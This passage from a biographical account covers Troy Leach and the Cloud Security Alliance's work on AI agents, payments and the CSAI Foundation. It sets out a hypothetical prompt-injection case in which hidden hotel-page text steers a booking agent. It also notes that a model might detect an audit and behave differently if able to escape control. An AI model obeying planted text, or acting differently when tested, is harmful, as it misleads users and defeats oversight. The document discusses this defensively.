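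This advice is sensible because a company that already knows where it uses AI and what data the AI can reach will find it easier to comply with the final rules, whatever they are. But following an unfinished framework cannot guarantee that a company will comply with a law that is still being written, and the Alliance had an interest in the advice because it was developing its own framework.

The slides also describe the Initiative's guidance as complementing "necessary government regulatory efforts", whereas in his 2014 testimony Leach had asked Congress to leave card security standards to the private sector. The phrase is from an organisation's mission statement, so it may not reflect a change in Leach's own opinion.

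Leach suggested new safety practices for more powerful models, "possibly adapted from Bio Lab Safety Levels". His reasons were the rapid growth in computing power and training data, and the unexpected abilities that resulted. Biological laboratories work at one of four levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. A similar system for AI would require stronger precautions as models become capable of more harm. Anthropic had already published a policy built on this analogy in September 2023. Leach did not propose levels or tests for assigning models to them. Assigning them is the difficult part, because developers may discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling.

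He ended with more familiar tools, including a checklist based on the one divers go through with a partner before entering the water. Its questions included whether the company was ready to respond to an incident and whether it checked its most important controls often. He also advised companies to "let STAR be a guide".

### How Leach came to AI

Leach does not seem to have explained in any published interview why he turned to AI. Techstrong TV's *Navigating Uncharted Technological Waters with Troy Leach* (2023), recorded at the Orlando conference, comes with a description of his ocean analogy but not of his motives. The closest he has come to explaining it is a slide titled "How my background has me cautiously optimistic", which lists PCI standards, the Alliance's standards and scuba diving.

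His route into AI therefore has to be inferred from the dates. He became Chief Strategy Officer in August 2022, and the Alliance released its first ChatGPT guidance the following April. By 4 August 2023 he was discussing AI in finance, including threats to identification, on a panel described in *Payments Expert Troy Leach on Regulations, Cloud and AI* (Delaney, 2023). The keynote followed in November. The simplest reading is that the Alliance moved into AI and Leach, as its strategist and speaker on finance, moved with it. He could also have helped push it in that direction, which would have been part of his job, but no public record shows this.

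His public work on AI in early 2024 still centred on finance. He warned in The Green Sheet that generative AI would produce fraudulent messages "at a volume and quality never before seen", and recommended asking customers for more than one proof of identity at every point of contact. In March, IBM (2024) published a video of him and its Chief Risk Officer, Aly Farooqui, discussing the EU AI Act and uses of generative AI in customer care and back-office work. In June 2025, Terrapinn listed frameworks for "secure cloud, AI, and other emerging technologies" among his responsibilities, but in 2026 the Alliance's own staff profile still gave his specialities as financial services, payments, cryptocurrency and government.

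## AI agents, payments and the CSAI Foundation, 2025 and 2026

Three and a half years after leaving the PCI Security Standards Council, Leach returned to its blog as an outside expert on AI. On 8 September 2025, Malone (2025) published an interview with him for *The AI Exchange*, a series in which companies describe how they use AI.

Leach said he and a colleague had started "AI Days" at the Alliance, workshops where they help each department find uses for generative AI. IT staff used it to write code and database queries faster, and marketing staff used it to create imaginary readers to refine their messages. The Alliance also used AI agents, systems that act with little human intervention, to recommend updates to its older research. Leach called the workshops a significant success, citing staff requests for more. Those requests suggest the workshops were popular, but he gave no figures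 for time saved or mistakes made.

### What Leach expected AI to do for compliance

Leach cited Valid-AI-ted, the Alliance's AI check of STAR questionnaires, as an example of what AI could do for payments, where merchants fill in similar self-assessment forms. Software could check millions of questionnaires for gaps and contradictions, far more than any staff could read. But it could assess only what merchants wrote, and somebody would first have to collect the forms. In 2009 Leach had complained that the Council never saw them.

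He also hoped that AI would continuously review a company's documents and flag changes, so that the company would comply with PCI DSS all year, not only during assessments. He had wanted year-round compliance since at least 2009. AI can help only if its information is current. If a shop connects a new computer to its card server and nobody updates the network diagram, even hourly checks of the diagram will miss the new connection.

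He also hoped AI would help tailor security training with examples from each employee's job, and help analysts spot rare signs of an attack. In support of the training, he cited a figure from the consulting firm EY that 94% of employees felt security became a personal goal if they had been trained within the past year. EY surveyed how employees felt about training in general, so the figure is weak evidence that tailoring lessons with AI would prevent breaches.

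Leach warned that generative AI can produce unexpected output, and said some payment companies' chatbots had already failed because customers asked things nobody had planned for. He worried more about agents, because companies often secure an employee's login but forget to limit what the employee's agent can reach. A clerk might have permission to view only one region's invoices, while the clerk's agent runs on an administrator's password and can issue refunds anywhere. This would break the PCI DSS rule that people get only the access their work requires. He also thought it unrealistic to assume defensive AI would always stay ahead of faked voices and faces.

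He recommended that companies new to AI first ask why they want it, then run a small pilot, assign people to monitor the results, and add AI to the security policy that PCI DSS already requires. He also advised keeping a fixed set of test questions and running them again after every change to the model, because an update can subtly alter its behaviour. A company using an agent would also need to test the agent's actions, since an agent can answer every question correctly and still pay the wrong supplier.

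### Agents that shop

Four months later, Leach discussed agents that buy things on a customer's behalf. Laszig (2026) interviewed him and other payments executives for *Agentic commerce, Part 1*, in the January issue of The Green Sheet. Leach mainly argued that the consumer had always been the most complex part of a transaction, and that the industry was now adding a non-human that "could drift into non-deterministic decisions". An agent given the same request twice might buy two different things.

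He therefore wanted several layers of protection, starting with establishing which agent is acting. The Green Sheet quoted him as saying that companies should treat agents as "another type of non-human identity", a term security staff use for accounts that belong to software. An agent would register much as a person applies for a credit card, then carry a token and cryptographic proof of its identity so that a shop could tell "good agents" from "bad bots". Leach pointed to schemes that already did some of this, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay.

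Leach suggested further layers to limit what a registered agent can do, including spending limits, restricted categories of goods, and "step-up" authorisation, which requires the owner's approval if a purchase is unusually expensive, frequent or bound for an unusual address. A "circuit breaker" stops an agent if it makes errors or someone manipulates it. He was also concerned about agents breaking the law by accident, for example by ignoring an age restriction or buying something illegal where the customer lives.

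In the same article, Thomas Mueller, chief executive of the payments company Rivero, gave stricter advice. He urged banks to use software with fixed rules and not to expose customers to large language models at all. He noted that Air Canada had to pay a refund after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Mueller's advice is safer for a bank's own customer service, but a bank can't choose which shopping agents its customers use, so it needs something like Leach's limits for payments from those agents.

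Leach also wanted broader controls on communication between people and agents. He brought up the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed as a common way for agents to connect to other systems. He told Laszig that MCP in its current form might resemble POP3 and IMAP, the decades-old protocols that email programs use to fetch messages. Both are still widely used despite inherent weaknesses, and companies have had to add layers of security around them. The original POP3, for example, let programs send passwords in readable text, and encryption came later.

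In September he had sounded more positive about MCP. He told the Council he was encouraged by its rapid adoption, which would make companies less dependent on one supplier and could reduce "systemic risk". The two comments are compatible, since a common protocol can be both useful and poorly secured. But the email comparison weakens the claim about systemic risk, because when everyone uses the same protocol, everyone shares its flaws and replacing it becomes very hard.

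### An agent books a trip

The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 blog post *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?*, which does not mention Leach, uses the example of a traveller who asks an assistant for the best flight to Chicago next Thursday and a hotel within walking distance of the conference centre. The assistant must stay within a travel budget, use reward points "if it makes sense", and pay without asking again.

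Suppose the traveller's budget is $900 and their bank requires step-up approval for any purchase above $600. The agent finds a non-refundable flight for $540 and pays. It then books a hotel for $410. The bank sees a registered agent with a valid token making two purchases below the limit, and approves both. The traveller is $50 over budget. Every check on the agent's identity worked, but the bank can't tell what the traveller told the agent to do.

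A $900 cap on the token would have stopped the second payment but left the traveller with a flight and no hotel. The agent needed to price the whole trip before buying any of it, and to check with the traveller if the total was too high.

Other failures are harder to catch with spending limits. A hotel's web page could contain hidden text instructing the agent to choose a worse room at a higher price, or to hand over the traveller's loyalty account details. If the price stays below $600, the booking looks ordinary to the bank. If the conference is cancelled on Tuesday and the traveller tells the assistant to stop, the payment token may still be valid until Thursday. The Cloud Security Alliance asks whether a consumer can withdraw an agent's authority instantly, and how long that authority should last.

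The traveller might then dispute the hotel charge. Banks usually settle such disputes by asking whether the customer approved the payment, but in this case the customer approved a trip without seeing the hotel first. In its post, the Alliance asks whether the user here has authorised a specific payment, a merchant, a category of purchases or an outcome. It is also unclear who should bear the loss. Mastercard, which runs one of the schemes Leach recommended, says it is working with partners to determine whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay for an agent's mistake.

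A good record of the agent's actions would help settle the dispute, but many companies can't produce one even for their own agents. In a March 2026 study listed among the Cloud Security Alliance's *Press Releases*, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

### What financial firms expected

The blog post drew on the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of the financial industry, *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026*, published on 8 June 2026. Of the respondents, 85% believed that agents would "initiate and execute payment transactions" for consumers, and 65% thought this would require "an entirely new model for authorization".

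Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells software for protecting data and governing autonomous programs, so it has a commercial interest in results that show a need for more control. The survey received 340 responses, according to Cognetryx, another software vendor. If the sample were random, the 65% would be accurate to about five percentage points, but the larger uncertainty is whether the respondents were typical of the industry. The 85% is a forecast by people in finance and does not measure how soon it would happen or how many customers would want it.

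The figures on current use are more informative. Some 62% said their organisation used AI agents. Among those organisations, 55% kept a person actively overseeing the agents, 33% let them act alone in low-risk situations, and 5% let them act alone on critical matters. The Alliance called the 5% figure "strategically significant" and concluded that the industry had already moved from AI that assists to AI that acts. If Cognetryx's count is right, that figure represents about ten responses, which is very little evidence for a claim about a whole industry. More worrying, 20% reported security incidents involving AI, and another 21% did not know whether they had had any.

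In the press release about the survey, Leach told the Cloud Security Alliance that the successful institutions would be those that could "prove they can maintain control" as AI took on more decisions. His comment makes him a spokesman for the results, but is not evidence that he designed the survey or wrote the report.

### The CSAI Foundation

On 23 March 2026, at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, the Alliance launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate body for this work that grew out of its AI Safety Initiative (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Foundation is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a tax-exempt charity under US law.

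The Alliance gave two reasons for creating the CSAI Foundation. First, companies were moving from experiments with AI to agents that act on their own, so the risk now lay in how agents connect and what they may do, as well as in the models. Second, a dedicated organisation could work faster and on a larger scale. The Foundation's mission for 2026 was "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". The control plane is the set of systems that identify agents, decide what they may do, coordinate them and monitor their behaviour. In the trip example, it would include the agent's registration, its spending limit and the record of its purchases.

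| Programme | What the Alliance planned in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Observatory | Monitor agents in real use and catalogue their security flaws |
| Agentic Best Practices | Write guidance on agents' identities, permissions and payments |
| Education, Credentialing & Awareness | Train and certify executives, security staff and high-school students |
| CxOtrust for Agentic AI | Brief senior executives and hold private discussions with them |
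| Global Assurance & Trust | Expand the version of STAR that covers AI, with help from Valid-AI-ted |
| Future Forward Initiatives | Run a live environment for agents, certify agents themselves and study catastrophic risk |

The first programme made less progress than planned. The Alliance had said the Observatory would assign official identification numbers to flaws in AI agents as part of CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In April it gained the authority to assign CVE numbers, but initially only for flaws in its own software tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*.

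The Foundation also took over two existing documents that April. Vanta, a corporate member of the Alliance, contributed a specification for controlling an agent's actions while it runs. Josh Woodruff, founder of MassiveScale.AI, agreed to hand over a framework that applies "zero trust" security to agents. The existing leaders of both projects stayed in charge.

#### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The most ambitious project is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, an extension of the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of security objectives for AI. The annex covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems and other large, irreversible harms to society. It is much closer to what "AI safety" usually means than most of the Alliance's earlier work. The Alliance planned four phases from June 2026 to December 2027, ending with a report on the state of controls for these risks.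 In March it had also discussed pilot audits of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

The Cloud Security Alliance said the Annex would concentrate on "what can actually be tested in production". This focus makes the Annex practical to audit but may leave out the hardest problems. An auditor can check that a company has a way to shut down a model, that staff have practised using it and that someone has the authority to order a shutdown. It is much harder to test whether a model would behave differently if it could escape control, because the auditor would have to create that opportunity safely and the model might detect the test.

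In his 2023 keynote, Leach had suggested a related idea, safety practices modelled on the containment levels of biological laboratories. The launch announcements do not credit him with the Annex.

#### Funders and security vendors

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports AI safety work, backed the launch of both the Foundation and the Annex. It is also one of the Foundation's four "Vanguard" members, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026). The other three, Qualys, Rubrik and Zscaler, sell security products, and Qualys hosted Leach's 2023 keynote. In its 4 August announcement, the Alliance did not state how much any member paid or what decisions members could influence.

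On 3 August the Foundation also opened an AI Resilience Center of Excellence with Rubrik as its lead founding partner, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence* (2026). The center works on protecting and recovering data and systems when companies use AI agents, which is close to what Rubrik sells.

It makes sense to involve such companies because they see attacks on many customers and have engineers who can tell whether a proposed control would work. Kavitha Mariappan of Rubrik argued that no company could solve these problems alone. But a vendor benefits if guidance describes the problem in a way that fits its product. A company reading the center's advice on agents should therefore check whether it could follow that advice with a competitor's product, or without buying anything.

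The Foundation is a separate legal entity, as Williams (2026) noted in *Cloud Security Alliance launches CSAI for agentic AI*, but it is not very independent of the Alliance, which created it, speaks for it in press releases and chose one of its own executives to run it. The Alliance nonetheless calls it "independent". Vendors also have a formal role in the Alliance's wider AI work, because any corporate member can join a council that provides "oversight of our AI activities" and helps shape strategy, according to the Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council*. A parallel council of non-profit organisations also oversees the AI Safety Initiative and could offset some of the vendors' influence if its members have a real say.

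### Leach's appointment

Leach became the Foundation's Executive Director in September 2026. He probably also remains Chief Strategy Officer of the Alliance, since Lagonsin, reporting the appointment on 15 September, described him as "currently" holding that post and wrote that the new one "expands" his role. However, Reavis called the move a "promotion", and neither he nor Leach was quoted as saying that Leach would keep the old job.

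Leach took over almost six months after the launch, so he inherited the six programmes and most of the partners. He may well have helped to plan them, since the Alliance's strategy was his job, but Reavis did not say so. Reavis praised Leach's understanding of how security standards change with technology and thought it would be especially valuable for autonomous systems.

In a prepared statement that Lagonsin quoted, Leach said that safeguards succeed when the people affected work together on outcomes that are "technically sound, operationally practical, and worthy of public trust". He wanted to use donations to pay for "timely research and other practical cybersecurity needs". He also sits on the national board of Grateful Giving, a charity that collects very small donations. He did not name a first project or say which of the six programmes would come first. The Annex is already scheduled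 to produce its final report by the end of 2027.
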